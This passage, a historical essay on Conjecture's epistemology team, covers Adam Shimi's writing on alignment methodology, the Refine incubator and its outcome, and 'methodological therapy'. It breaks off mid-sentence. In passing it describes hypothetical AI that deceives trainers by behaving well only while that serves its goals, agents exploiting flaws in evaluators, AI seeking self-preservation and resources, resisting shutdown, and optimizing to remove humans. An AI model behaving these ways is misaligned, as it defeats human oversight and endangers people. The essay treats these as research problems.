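# Conjecture's epistemology team and Adam Shimi's work on how to do alignment research

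## The team and its case for many ways of doing alignment research (2021 to August 2022)

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend. Some alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. Others do conceptual alignment research, using mainly argument and theory to work out what the problem is and how to solve it. In 2022 the London company Conjecture had a team that studied how alignment researchers produce knowledge and how they might do it better. The team drew heavily on the history and philosophy of science. It called this work epistemology, a word philosophers use more broadly for the theory of knowledge. Adam Shimi led the team, and its other members were Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux.

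Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture. When it launched publicly in April 2022, the company reported venture capital from investors including Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried (Conjecture, 2022). The founders chose to run a business with products, which they expected to bring in investment quickly, and they kept complete control of it. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open language models, or had been independent researchers, like Shimi. The research plan included new ways of thinking about language models, interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) and the "history and philosophy of alignment". For the last of these, the company planned to map the existing approaches, translate between them, revisit ideas that researchers had dropped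 too soon and propose new ones.

### Research without access to the problem

In *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* (2021), Shimi set out his starting point by comparing alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. A doctor with that task has no patients to examine and no way to try a drug. Shimi thought alignment researchers were in a worse position, because the technology that would cause their problem did not exist either. Scientists check their models against the world, and engineers try a design, watch it fail and repair it. In 2021 alignment researchers could do these things only with toy problems or with language models that might not resemble the AI they worried about.

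Shimi still thought experiments had some value, but he claimed that they lose their usual privileged status in alignment. Researchers should therefore use every "epistemic strategy" (a way of producing knowledge) they can find, he argued, and they should state which one they are using. He thought people misunderstand each other when researchers leave this unstated. In his view, machine learning researchers assume that a sound experiment must be relevant to alignment, critics dismiss theoretical work because it looks odd, and newcomers pick up the vocabulary without learning how to contribute.

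His examples came from theoretical computer science. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that most goals give an agent reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Alex Turner and colleagues later proved a version of this for environments with certain symmetries. If you take any goal and shuffle which states it rewards, a majority of the resulting goals will favour such behaviour. Neither argument shows that developers would pick one of those goals. Shimi compared this reasoning to smoothed analysis, a technique that Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng invented to explain why the simplex algorithm runs fast in practice although its worst case takes exponential time. The bad inputs are like steep, isolated peaks on a plain, and a small random change to the input takes you off them. In alignment, the peaks are the goals we would want, the ones without dangerous subgoals, and they are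 just as easy to miss. The comparison also suggests possible objections. Developers might choose goals in a way that aims at the peaks, or the peaks might be broader among the goals that people would seriously consider. Shimi examined other results in this way in a series of posts, *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment*.

Readers from other fields doubted that alignment was so unusual. An experimental neuroscientist commented that people in that field also struggle to find the right question, even though they can study brains directly. Shimi agreed, but replied that a better comparison would be trying to cure a disease of the human brain by studying only the brains of very old ancestral species. A reader who had done a PhD on the early universe recognised the same obstacles there, and reported that cosmologists mostly fell back on personal intuition. This somewhat supports Shimi's account of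 the obstacles, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to borrow a solution from cosmology.

### Productive mistakes

In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi (2022) wrote that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal, but that the field was still making progress through productive mistakes. A productive mistake is an approach that fails as a full solution but reveals something later work can build on. Shimi adapted the phrase from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired his friend Yutaka Taniyama for making many mistakes "mostly in the right direction". One of Shimi's examples is Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, which at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's.

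He then reviewed current conceptual work, raising a doubt about each item and noting a merit. Steve Byrnes was studying how to align an AI that learns as the human brain does. Shimi was not convinced that anyone would build such an AI first, but thought Byrnes had found a sound way to apply results from neuroscience to alignment. Shimi also thought Turner's theorems might misdescribe how people select goals in real life, but that the formal treatment had made this mismatch easier to see.

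Alignment researchers liked to ask which of their colleagues they would want ten copies of. In the essay, Shimi also argued that this question was misleading, because one person working from one angle can extract only so much evidence, and a tenth copy would mostly find what the others had already found. He pointed out that Einstein was a weaker mathematician than Henri Poincaré, who had worked on the same problem. Einstein's strength was seeing what the known laws of physics already implied.

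### What other fields can take for granted

Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (June 2022) lists six assumptions that are safe in much of science and engineering but not in alignment, which makes alignment harder to study. The phrase "epistemological vigilance" comes from the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard by way of the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron, who used it for the habit of stating and questioning one's assumptions. "Optimization" in the table means pushing the world towards particular states.

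| Assumption | Where it usually helps | Why alignment may break it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness: the forces at work have limits that one can estimate | Bridge design | Nobody knew a limit, short of the laws of physics, on how far an AI could change the world |
| Direct access: one can experiment on the thing itself | Fluids, chemicals, brains | The AI in question did not exist |
| Iteration: one can fail safely and try again | Rocket engineering | The first failure could be a catastrophe |
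| Relaxed ergodicity: averaging over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later | Gas in a box | Strong optimization makes improbable outcomes probable |
| Closedness: one can study the thing apart from its surroundings | Laboratory physics | A strong optimizer would exploit details that the model leaves out |
| Newtonian reaction: a push has a predictable effect | Structural engineering | The system may reach the same result by another route |

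The engineers who built the Saturn V rocket for the Moon missions relied on iteration, for example. Secondary engines blew up and metal sheets warped under simulated temperatures of outer space, so the engineers tested everything in as many conditions as they could and repaired it until it stopped breaking. When a test failed, they lost an engine. With an AI that can change the world faster than anyone can intervene, the first serious failure may leave nobody to run a second test. Researchers must then either solve the problem before they switch the system on or find a guarantee that they can test it safely, which Shimi thought almost as hard. For the same reason, they can't get around their lack of direct access to such systems by waiting to study them once they exist.

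The Newtonian assumption fails even in an ordinary science such as cancer research, where a tumour may adapt to having some of its signalling pathways blocked by using the others. Shimi's parallel example in alignment was deception. Developers might train an AI out of its visible misbehaviour and get one that behaves well only while that serves its own goals. Readers disliked the name "Newtonian", and Shimi had asked for a better one. In reply, he restated the assumption more plainly as the idea that you can predict what an intervention will do without understanding the mechanism inside.

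Shimi asked only that researchers consider these assumptions, and he welcomed arguments that one of them holds. In an appendix, Conjecture took the stronger position that all six fail by default, so researchers must either do without them or enforce some version of them. Shimi granted that each problem has precedents in other fields, but thought alignment was unusual in combining them. The six assumptions are not independent, however. Shimi observed that without bounds a failed first try could be arbitrarily bad, which undermines iteration, and that without iteration researchers cannot wait for direct access. The case against nearly all of them rests on one premise, that AI will optimize the world very strongly and that we will be unable to interrupt it. If capabilities rise in steps small enough to correct, several of the assumptions hold again at once.

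One reader challenged this premise, arguing that engineers have already optimized the world heavily and that it is far from certain that a superintelligence could do things humans cannot. Another replied that it would be enough for the AI to learn in a year or two what humans would need a century to discover and defend against.

### Unbounded atomic optimization

In July Shimi gave the premise a name. The essay Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022) describes alignment as the problem of dealing with "unbounded atomic optimization". The words have particular meanings:

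- Optimization is pushing the physical world towards a given set of states. It takes more of it to hit a small or distant target, to hit it with high probability, or to keep the world there afterwards.
- Unbounded means finite but without a known limit. Kings and emperors had enormous power, and still died on schedule.
- Atomic means uninterruptible in practice. Shimi borrowed the word from distributed computing, where no other process can observe an atomic operation half done.

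A system can be atomic because it is too fast for anyone to stop, as an explosively self-improving AI would be, or because stopping it would take an agreement that governments and companies fail to reach. Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Andrew Critch had each described risks of the second, slower kind.

Shimi wanted the abstraction to move the debate away from particular scenarios. People who found the explosive scenario silly tended to dismiss AI risk altogether, though the danger could arise in other ways. Because the abstraction covers all the scenarios, it is at least as probable as any one of them. This reasoning applies to the mechanism but not to the catastrophe, since most scenarios, as Shimi said, also require something to be wrong with the goal. He used the abstraction to ask what could be wrong with it. For example, someone might instruct an AI to have the United States produce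 20 billion paperclips a year, about twice the current figure. Many acceptable worlds meet this modest target. But if the AI must also make sure that production reaches the target and never falls below it, it will optimize further for certainty, and the worlds where success is most certain may be those rebuilt around paperclip production, with no humans to interfere.

The abstraction also helped Shimi distinguish AI alignment from problems such as aligning a society, where change is slow enough for people to notice mistakes and correct them. Rival research programmes could be derived from it by filling in different details: neural networks trained by present methods for what the field calls prosaic alignment, the learning algorithms of the human brain for Byrnes's programme, and the economy as a whole for Critch's. Shimi called the abstraction his own productive mistake and admitted that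 it mostly assumes the problem is hard. One reader objected that he had misdescribed the early theoretical work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the reader thought assumed nothing about how programmers would write the first powerful AI. Shimi conceded that he could be wrong about that.

### Four levels of pluralism

Methodological pluralism is the view that a field should pursue several methods and framings at once. In *Levels of Pluralism* (2022), Shimi contrasted it with Thomas Kuhn's picture of science, in which a mature field works within one paradigm at a time. He also distinguished four levels at which a field can be pluralist.

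Individual pluralism is variety within the work of one researcher or one tradition. The philosopher Adrian Currie calls historical scientists "methodological omnivores", and Shimi repeated Currie's example of a burial at the Maya city of Tikal. To reconstruct the human sacrifice behind it, archaeologists combined the pathology of the remains, isotopes that indicate where the victims came from, reports by colonial missionaries, oral narratives, architecture and images.

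Approach pluralism means making several attempts at the same version of a problem. Shimi relied here on Hasok Chang's history of chemistry, *Is Water H2O?* (2012). When chemists of the early nineteenth century passed a current through water, hydrogen came off at one electrode and oxygen at the other. If the current was breaking up water molecules, it was hard to explain why the two gases appeared inches apart. Ritter argued that water was an element and that the gases were compounds of water with negative and positive electricity. Chemists who held that water was a compound variously proposed an imbalance around each electrode, an invisible transport of one gas across the water, or a chain of molecules exchanging partners. The question was left open, and chemists kept using several systems. Arrhenius's later theory of ions drew on the systems of Berzelius, Faraday and Clausius, and Chang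 argues that he could not have reached it by that path if one system had held a monopoly.

Operationalization pluralism is variety in how researchers make the problem concrete. Chemists of John Dalton's time knew that 8 grams of oxygen combine with 1 gram of hydrogen to make water. If hydrogen's atomic weight is 1 and a water molecule has x atoms of hydrogen and y of oxygen, then oxygen's atomic weight is 8x/y. That gives 8 if water is HO and 16 if it is H2O, and no amount of weighing could show which formula was right. Different chemists therefore made the idea of an atom concrete by weight, by volume, by what could replace what in a compound, or by what electrolysis could separate. Each system worked well on some substances, and by the 1860s chemists had combined enough of them to agree on the formulas.

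Problem pluralism means working on different problems altogether. Shimi distrusted it because he thought researchers who can choose their problems drift to the easy ones, and he could not think of a historical example of it succeeding.

Shimi acknowledged that a single approach can succeed. Newtonian mechanics made great progress with one approach, and comparative linguists reconstructed the ancestor of the Indo-European languages with a single method. To explain when variety is useful, he described a problem as a space with many dimensions and pieces of evidence as objects scattered in it. An operationalization projects the space so that people can see into it. If the evidence is concentrated in one rich area, a field should focus there. If it lies in several places, or shows up only under different projections, the field needs several approaches or several operationalizations. Shimi expected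 pluralism to help most at these two levels.

Shimi added to this case in two short posts in August. In *Shapes of Mind and Pluralism in Alignment* (2022), he proposed that people differ in what evidence they can uncover, and asserted that the evidence in alignment is dispersed, so no single trick is enough. In *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy* (2022), he complained that Karl Popper, Kuhn and even the self-described anarchist Paul Feyerabend had looked for a few rules that fit every science. His counterexample was that physicists tend to assume the unknown function behind their data is simple and mathematically well behaved, a strategy that might not work in another field.

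The LessWrong index *Conjecture (org)* dates an earlier post, *Mosaic and Palimpsests: Two Shapes of Research*, to 12 July 2022. A mosaic grows tile by tile, while a palimpsest is a page that later writers scrape and write over. The development of the theory of ions looks more like a palimpsest.

### From "none suffices" to "pursue many"

Shimi's case for pursuing many approaches depends on his claim that the evidence in alignment is dispersed, which he supported with an analogy to chemistry and an intuition. Without that claim, even if no current approach suffices, researchers could all work on improving the best one. Shimi could not yet tell from inside the field whether alignment resembles nineteenth-century chemistry or comparative linguistics. He wrote in *Levels of Pluralism* that turning his geometric picture into criteria that could be applied to alignment was a "massive" next step.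 His warning that strategies can fail when moved from one field to another also applies to pursuing many approaches, a strategy he had learned largely from chemistry.

The historical record is also a biased sample, because historians write about the odd ideas that worked. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* concedes that most weird ideas will be garbage, but adds that many brilliant ones looked like garbage at first. A commenter who favoured variety replied that a lot of garbage had looked like garbage too, and asked whether the hidden successes had shared any feature that people could have recognised at the time. Suppose, for illustration, that nine out of ten breakthroughs looked like garbage at first, and that for every ten breakthroughs there were ten thousand ideas that looked like garbage. An idea that looks like garbage would then have just under a one in a thousand chance of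 being a breakthrough. Someone deciding what to fund needs to know that chance, but the history Shimi cites is evidence about how often breakthroughs looked like garbage.

The same commenter also argued that variety may be a by-product of many people thinking carefully, in which case pushing for it directly could produce wacky proposals from people who gave up on principled thinking too early. The commenter added that a history of odd ideas proving useful for *something* is weak evidence when one particular problem needs solving. Shimi's own example of computer science illustrates this. The field grew out of the debate over the foundations of mathematics, but David Hilbert never got the provably complete and consistent foundations he wanted, because Kurt Gödel proved they were impossible.

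Another commenter, who knew Shimi as a colleague, thought alignment might be unsolvable in the same way and wanted at least a few people to look for a proof. Shimi told the commenter privately that he was open to impossibility arguments and shared a classic paper about such proofs in distributed computing. In a footnote he added to *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* in June, he wrote that if there were good reasons to think the problem impossible, researchers should check them and then try to convince everyone to stop the race.

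A new approach also takes researchers away from existing ones, and some approaches may yield nothing until several people have worked on them for years. Shimi deliberately left out of *Levels of Pluralism* whether a field has the resources for the ideal amount of variety. He wanted to find the ideal first and deal with psychology and institutions afterwards, and he acknowledged that this might be a mistake if those factors matter enough. For alignment they probably do. Chemists needed about half a century after Dalton to settle the formula of water, and Shimi was working with a deadline of 5 to 15 years. He answered that a short deadline is a reason to learn how to speed science up. That is a reasonable hope, but it leaves open how many approaches a small field can support in the meantime.

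Shimi did not welcome every method. In the comments on *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*, a reader trained in formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to design and check software) objected that modern engineers design bridges by calculation, not tinkering. The reader recommended writing programs and safety proofs together, beginning with small, well-defined properties. Shimi, who had done his PhD in a formal methods laboratory, replied that the technique was far too slow, that verifying a single compiler had taken two years, and that nobody could supply the specification of alignment that a proof would need. He admitted to strong opinions on the "complete irrelevance" of formal methods for alignment. The reader still disagreed and replied with a long list of papers. Shimi may well have been right about how much work formal methods took in 2021, but he had advised the field to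 use every strategy it could find, and here he was rejecting one based on his own estimate of its prospects. Anyone who favors many approaches but has a limited budget must make such choices, as Shimi did in 2022 when he picked the first participants for Refine, an incubator for new conceptual researchers.

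## The Refine incubator and its results (April to November 2022)

In April 2022, Shimi advertised Refine as a paid three-month fellowship for people who wanted to become independent conceptual researchers. He modelled it on start-up incubators such as Y Combinator, which help founders build their own companies. Each participant would look for a research bet, meaning an idea promising enough to try for a few months, and Shimi would help them apply for money to pursue it. Participants did not have to work on Conjecture's research, and Shimi wanted bets he would not have thought of himself.

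### Why so few people tried new approaches

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (July 2022), Shimi blamed the shortage of new approaches on mentoring, mistaken beliefs about qualifications and a lack of feedback.

Most newcomers to conceptual research learned it from an established researcher. Shimi thought they also picked up the mentor's "ontological commitments", a way of seeing the problem that is hard to abandon once learned. Refine would instead use generalist mentors, who understand the problem well and can find value and flaws in almost any approach, but do not supervise students on a topic of their own. This would also save the time of established conceptual researchers, who were scarce. Shimi expected people who study the history and philosophy of science to suit the role. He was Refine's only generalist mentor in 2022.

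He also thought that candidates and the people who ran training programmes focused on the wrong qualifications. Many believed that a conceptual researcher must know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Shimi answered that a few key ideas were enough to start with, because the field had more breadth than depth. He added that much good work used only basic mathematics and philosophy, and that people could pick up the machine learning they needed. When he chose participants, he looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", the essayist and investor Paul Graham's phrase for founders who keep trying new things when an obstacle doesn't give way. He looked next for access to unusual ideas, and third for an understanding of alignment.

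Even established researchers got little feedback on work they posted to the Alignment Forum, and newcomers got almost none. People had to ask other researchers directly, and newcomers usually didn't know any. Refine would provide regular discussion of its participants' ideas.

Although Shimi was a generalist mentor, he had his own views on alignment, and participants spent more time on these than on anyone else's. Before the programme began, they read posts by Andrew Critch, John Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, who see alignment in quite different ways. The reading for the first two weeks then came mostly from Shimi's own work.

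### Twelve weeks in France and London

The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on risks to humanity's future, paid for the first cohort. The cohort ran from August to October 2022, starting in France for administrative reasons, then moving to Conjecture's London offices. Participants received a stipend, which Shimi had advertised as about $3,000 a month after tax, and Conjecture covered their travel and housing.

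The participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

In April Shimi had planned to spend the first month on models of alignment and a map of the field. By July he had cut this to two weeks. The first week covered productive mistakes, epistemological vigilance and pluralism, and the second covered a map of conceptual research and unbounded atomic optimization. For the remaining ten weeks, the participants were to repeat a loop:

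1. The participant comes up with an idea and explores it.
2. The participant and the mentor discuss what the idea assumes, where it fails and what might be worth keeping.
3. They close the idea if it is irrelevant or not a priority, or if they see no clear way to improve or extend it. The participant writes it up and starts on another.
4. Otherwise the idea stays open, and the participant explores the new directions that came out of the discussion.

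Writing up closed ideas fits Shimi's belief in productive mistakes, since nobody can build on a failure that stays in a notebook.

The participants also had occasional days for publishing blog posts. In *Refine's Second Blog Post Day*, Shimi reported fewer posts than on the first, but he thought even those who hadn't finished one had done interesting work while trying. By *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week*, in mid-September, he was pushing participants to generate ideas and leaving most of the work on clear presentation until October. One of the five was trying out a research support role by then and did not write a post.

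Shimi worried about how constant judgement would affect people whose work might show no results for years, and quoted a long passage on this from Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan*. His compromise was to evaluate people when he selected them and again after the programme, and to focus on helping them in between. At the end, participants would write up their research and get help finding grants or jobs. Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth had each agreed to look at the output of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them.

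### An idea goes through the loop

Paul Bricman collected his proposals in *Hypothesis Subspace*, a series of posts he wrote at Refine. The first was about "oversight leagues". When developers train an AI agent by having a second system, the evaluator, score its behaviour, the agent may learn to exploit flaws in the evaluator and score well without doing what people want. Bricman proposed making the agent and the evaluator compete continually so that both would improve, and giving the evaluator extra sources of information to keep it ahead. He borrowed partly from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, which learned by playing against a league of rivals.

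A reader asked what linked the property the evaluator learns to detect to actual alignment. Bricman replied that the evaluator could learn from the agent's endless stream of examples of what people do not want. But he also quoted Shimi's objection that many different end points of the process would be consistent with the initial examples, and that Bricman had no argument that it would reach the right one. For example, if every initial example of good behaviour were a truthful report that also pleased its reader, the evaluator could learn to reward either truth or pleasing people and still fit the examples. Bricman conceded that he was not sure the agent's pressure would push the evaluator all the way to accurate human preferences.

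His next proposal, the "ideological inference engine", started from a text such as a charter of norms. A language model would work out what the text implies for new situations, and a checker would rank the agent's possible actions by how well they fit. This proposal has much the same difficulty, because there is usually more than one way to extend a charter to a case its writers did not foresee. A third proposal was to tie an AI's internal representations to human ones. Bricman then turned to more general questions, such as how to describe alignment proposals in a common grammar and when a set of linked optimizing systems is stable. In several posts he thanked Shimi and other participants for discussions or advice.

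This is roughly the process Shimi had designed, in which participants published ideas, heard what was wrong with them and moved on. It is less clear whether the process produced anything radically new. Bricman came up with the details of an oversight league, but alignment researchers already knew the idea of training an AI against an evaluator.

### Zero out of five

Shimi published his retrospective, *What I Learned Running Refine*, on 24 November 2022. He had wanted to create more researchers like Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger and Byrnes, each with a radically different agenda. The cohort ended up as follows:

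| Participants | Position after the programme |
|---|---|
| 2 | Pursuing their own research bets, which were not radically different from established approaches |
| 1 | Still building a research bet |
| 1 | Had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (recruiting, training and supporting researchers) |
| 1 | Felt a need for more skills before working directly on alignment |

Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5 and wrote that the pilot had failed by its original measure. The score depends on how strictly you read the original aim. In April he had said that fellows should finish with a bet promising enough to fund, which they could investigate for another six months. Two of the five may have met that standard, though none met the stricter one.

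Refine had only five participants, so the fact that none found a radically new agenda is weak evidence against programmes like it. If each participant had an independent 10 percent chance of finding one, all five would still fail 59 percent of the time. That figure falls to 5 percent only if each participant's chance of success is about 45 percent, which would be remarkable for any research programme. The participants also shared one mentor and one reading list, so their results were not really independent, which makes the evidence weaker still. In 2024 a commenter who had talked to Shimi about Refine called his measure a bit harsh. The commenter expected very few new directions even from a programme that did everything right, and thought the most common successes would be variations on existing approaches.

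Shimi also listed several benefits. The participants had published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which he found exciting. They had become more productive and met many alignment researchers. In a leaving survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. I think this is good evidence that they valued their time there. It is weaker evidence about the effect on their research, since the people running the survey had also housed, paid and mentored them, and each participant had to guess how the alternative would have gone. A reader asked Shimi for statistics from earlier SERI MATS cohorts or similar programmes, but he knew of none.

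The retrospective reports little from outside evaluators. It mentions that "multiple alignment researchers" thought the participants had a deep model of the problem by the end. It does not name or count these researchers, or report whether the research excited them, which Shimi had planned to ask. A footnote adds that some participants already worked in alignment and that there was negative feedback too. Shimi argued that praise counts for more in a field that is usually negative. That is reasonable, but we would still need to know how many people praised the work and how many criticised it. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an outside assessment of Conjecture from June 2023, also judged that Refine had apparently missed its goals, but it relied on Shimi's retrospective for this and so is not independent evidence.

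### Shimi's explanation

Shimi thought he had not pursued the program's goal hard enough. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups for rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities with a strong interest in AI risk. The applicants were therefore alike in many ways, and he saw no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist without looking for one.

He would also have selected participants differently. He now thought an independent conceptual researcher had to want to start on the problem immediately, cope with the emotional and material difficulties of working alone, generate ideas, and make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on these traits, but each needed to improve on at least one. He had made only some of this explicit in the criteria he published in July, which did not mention coping with life as an independent researcher.

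The programme had consisted mostly of discussing unbounded atomic optimization and epistemological vigilance, and giving feedback on ideas. Shimi now wanted participants to begin with explicit exercises, a tour of current research and a determined attempt to find flaws in models of alignment. He thought he would have spent less effort translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment if they had understood the problem in detail from the start.

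These explanations are plausible, but with one cohort there was no way to tell which mattered most. Shimi's recommendation that newcomers learn more about the field at the beginning is also in tension with his earlier worry that they absorb its ways of thinking too early. Perhaps newcomers can study many approaches critically without becoming attached to one. Refine did not test that, and its shortened study period gave participants less time for such study than the April plan would have.

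In a review of its first eight months, published the day before Shimi's retrospective, Conjecture similarly judged that Refine had turned out better as field-building than as research. Most participants had said that the main benefit was greater immersion in the field and a better understanding of the hard parts of alignment. Chin, for example, had already read the standard books and taken an introductory course, but realised only after joining Refine and talking with people there that the central argument was still missing, namely how an AI with the wrong goals would end up killing everyone. Learning this is valuable, though it brings a newcomer closer to the field's existing view of the problem.

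By November Shimi also doubted that he had chosen the right target. He wrote that creating new researchers leaves the next generation to answer the hardest question, which is what concretely needs to be done to solve alignment. That might be sensible if there were plenty of time or if he had no ideas of his own, but he expected little time, and his epistemology team was already working on the question. He also thought he was doing a worse job of field-building than most field-builders he knew. Conjecture did not plan to run a second cohort of Refine.

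Shimi had argued that one person working from one angle can find only so much of the evidence, but he now judged that pursuing his own angle was a better use of his time than helping other people find theirs. His decision shows how hard it is to act on the case for variety, but it doesn't refute that case, since it was only about how to spend his own time.

### The argument with MATS

SERI MATS (Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars) matches newcomers with established researchers. Shimi called this the "accelerated PhD" model and thought it trained people for existing agendas. He also criticised the most recent AI Safety Camp, in which he had taken part, for following the same model, and the AGI Safety Fundamentals course for being strongly influenced by the views of its designer, Richard Ngo. He had more hope for PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings in researchers from other fields, although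 it did not necessarily aim to produce new approaches.

Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, addressed the general worry about deference in a May 2023 post, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. MATS told its scholars to "download but don't defer", that is, to learn their mentors' models without simply accepting them. One month into the in-person phase, each scholar had to submit a plan that named the threat their project addressed and explained how the research would help. Scholars spent far more time with one another than with mentors, and MATS housed scholars from different research groups together and mixed them in discussion groups. Several scholars changed mentors when their interests diverged.

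The organisers also defended mentorship. They argued in the comments that if nobody learns what experienced researchers know, the field fills with naive and overconfident ideas, and novices may all make the same basic mistakes. They also recognised that the field gets stuck in its existing paradigms if everybody defers to those researchers. They thought failing to learn from experienced researchers was the more basic problem, so they required mentors and then added measures against deference.

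Kidd's post describes what MATS did to encourage independence but doesn't measure how well it worked. Refine doesn't support Shimi's side much either, because it removed the specialist mentors and its participants still ended up with bets close to established approaches. Mentorship may narrow people's thinking, but drawing Refine's participants from the same communities and giving them all the same reading may have been enough to narrow theirs.

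The two sides' views were also closer than this suggests. Shimi praised MATS in his retrospective and had shared his ideas about productive mistakes and the history of science with its organisers. A participant in the first MATS pilot remembered it as more open-ended than later rounds. Another commenter objected to Shimi's premise, arguing that with limited resources and little time the field should develop perhaps five to seven conceptual approaches, or even fewer. One of the MATS organisers disagreed with Shimi less strongly and saw some chance that alignment would need radically new paradigms.

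### The participants and programmes since

Shimi predicted in 2022 that most, if not all, of the participants would make relevant contributions to the field. He set no date and did not say what would count, so the forecast is easy to satisfy. Bricman later worked with others on *Elements of Computational Philosophy*, a project to turn basic philosophical notions into forms that current AI can use, whose first volume is about truth and truth-seeking. This project seems closer to the unorthodox work that Refine was looking for and counts in favour of the forecast. But one participant's project is not enough to judge a forecast about a cohort of five, and it does not show how much Refine contributed.

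Shimi said that outreach to people with very different backgrounds was the part of Refine he least expected later MATS cohorts to replace. Kidd's figures from 2023 support this. The median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety and effective altruist channels. It had begun to advertise more widely, on Twitter and on Rob Miles's video channels about AI safety, but this was still far from seeking out people in fields such as sociology. However, three MATS alumni had started alignment teams or organisations, including Apollo Research, so a mentor-led programme could produce people who went on to work independently.

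PIBBSS had a better chance than Refine of reaching unusual people. In 2022 Shimi said its cohort was more diverse than Refine's, but noted that it too had trouble reaching people in the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. He thought there was a real chance that it would eventually reach them.

Funding was an obstacle for any successor to Refine. In 2024 MATS reported that the funders of independent research it had interviewed mostly wanted proposals within a few existing directions, rather than many speculative new agendas. One of its organisers wrote in the comments that MATS wanted to keep supporting novel ideas where it could, "but we aren't Refine". A critic replied that MATS should try to influence what funders want instead of only catering to it. In a later round of MATS interviews, most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research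 paradigms to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the everyday work of carrying out research.

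## Methodological therapy (September 2022)

While Refine was running, the epistemology team turned to alignment researchers who already had agendas. In *Methodological Therapy*, Shimi (2022) admitted that the team had so far failed to explain, to itself or to outside reviewers, how a better theory of research would speed up alignment in the short time Conjecture expected to have. He now proposed helping researchers notice and revise their habits of thought about how research must proceed. With only three people, the team put off work with newcomers and field-builders, expecting that whatever helped the experts could be adapted for them later. Teixeira contributed the interviews and the focus on these habits, Clothiaux the search for alternatives, and Shimi the overall framing and the comparison with therapy.

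### What researchers found costly

The team interviewed John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Abram Demski and Steve Byrnes, along with researchers at Conjecture and participants in Refine. It asked them where their work got stuck and how they spent their time. Some named bottlenecks. Others saw none, but described activities that took a great deal of effort. Four activities came up often, here with the most frequently mentioned first:

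1. running experiments
2. formalising intuitions
3. unifying scattered insights into a coherent picture
4. proving theorems

Shimi listed the problems in order of how often they came up but gave no counts, so experiments may have come first by one mention or by many. Several interviewees worked for Conjecture or were in its incubator. The list is a reasonable guide to what these people struggled with, but it is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

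The team noticed that none of these four activities seemed strictly necessary for producing knowledge. The more obvious response would have been to speed them up, for example by hiring engineers to run the experiments. Shimi quoted the novelist Neil Gaiman's advice to writers that readers are almost always right that something is wrong and almost always wrong about how to fix it. Similarly, a researcher who struggles to run experiments may need an easier way to get the same knowledge, or a broader idea of what experiments are for. Someone who thinks experiments exist only to refute hypotheses may never run one just to see what happens.

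### How a method becomes cached

A cached methodology is a habitual view of how research must proceed that the researcher no longer notices or questions. The word "cached" comes from computing, where a program stores a result to avoid computing it again, which saves time until the inputs change. A research method also starts out useful. For example, a person who understands controlled experiments can learn things that others can't. Shimi argued that after enough success, the method stops looking like one option among several and comes to seem part of the world. It then tends to survive unless it fails spectacularly.

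The harm comes when a researcher takes the method to a problem it suits badly, then blames slow progress on the difficulty of the problem instead of the method. Shimi's examples were the sciences that copied physics in areas where its methods no longer worked, and the textbook "scientific method", which leaves out where good hypotheses come from. He did not yet have a general account of why methods fail to transfer, but he worked on one later.

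He took much of this picture from Gaston Bachelard, the French philosopher behind "epistemological vigilance". Bachelard called an ingrained idea that blocks understanding an epistemological obstacle. One of his examples was the eighteenth-century naturalist Réaumur, who explained the behaviour of air by likening it to a sponge, an image so familiar that it seemed to need no explanation. An epistemological rupture occurs when scientists recognise such an obstacle and rebuild their thinking without it. Bachelard compared this process to psychoanalysis, which is where the team got the word "therapy". He also wrote of a "philosophy of *non*", referring to the "non" in non-Euclidean geometry, which extended Euclid's geometry without discarding it.

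Shimi's examples of ruptures came from physics. Einstein had to give up the assumption that all observers agree on which events are simultaneous, and Faraday and Maxwell had to give up the idea that bodies act on each other directly across empty space. These were beliefs about nature, while the team was looking for beliefs about how to do research. In both cases, physicists working on the problem uncovered the assumption themselves. These examples are good evidence that scientists can hold an assumption without noticing it, but they aren't evidence of whether an outside therapist could find it for them.

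Shimi saw a resemblance to Kuhn's scientific revolutions, and said that French philosophers found Kuhn's book unexciting because the idea had been in their university courses for over 50 years. If he meant Bachelard's version, 50 years is too long, because Bachelard published his first book in the late 1920s and Kuhn's came out in 1962.

### Six questions for one researcher

The team thought a therapist had to stay in conversation with researchers, or the work would become an academic exercise. It also thought that listening would achieve little without a wider knowledge of how people have done research, and that bad therapy could do real damage. Shimi therefore proposed six guiding questions. A therapist could use them, for example, with a researcher who conjectures that AI agents trained in a certain way never resist being switched off. This researcher believes that a statement must be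 proved before anyone can rely on it, and has spent four months looking for a proof.
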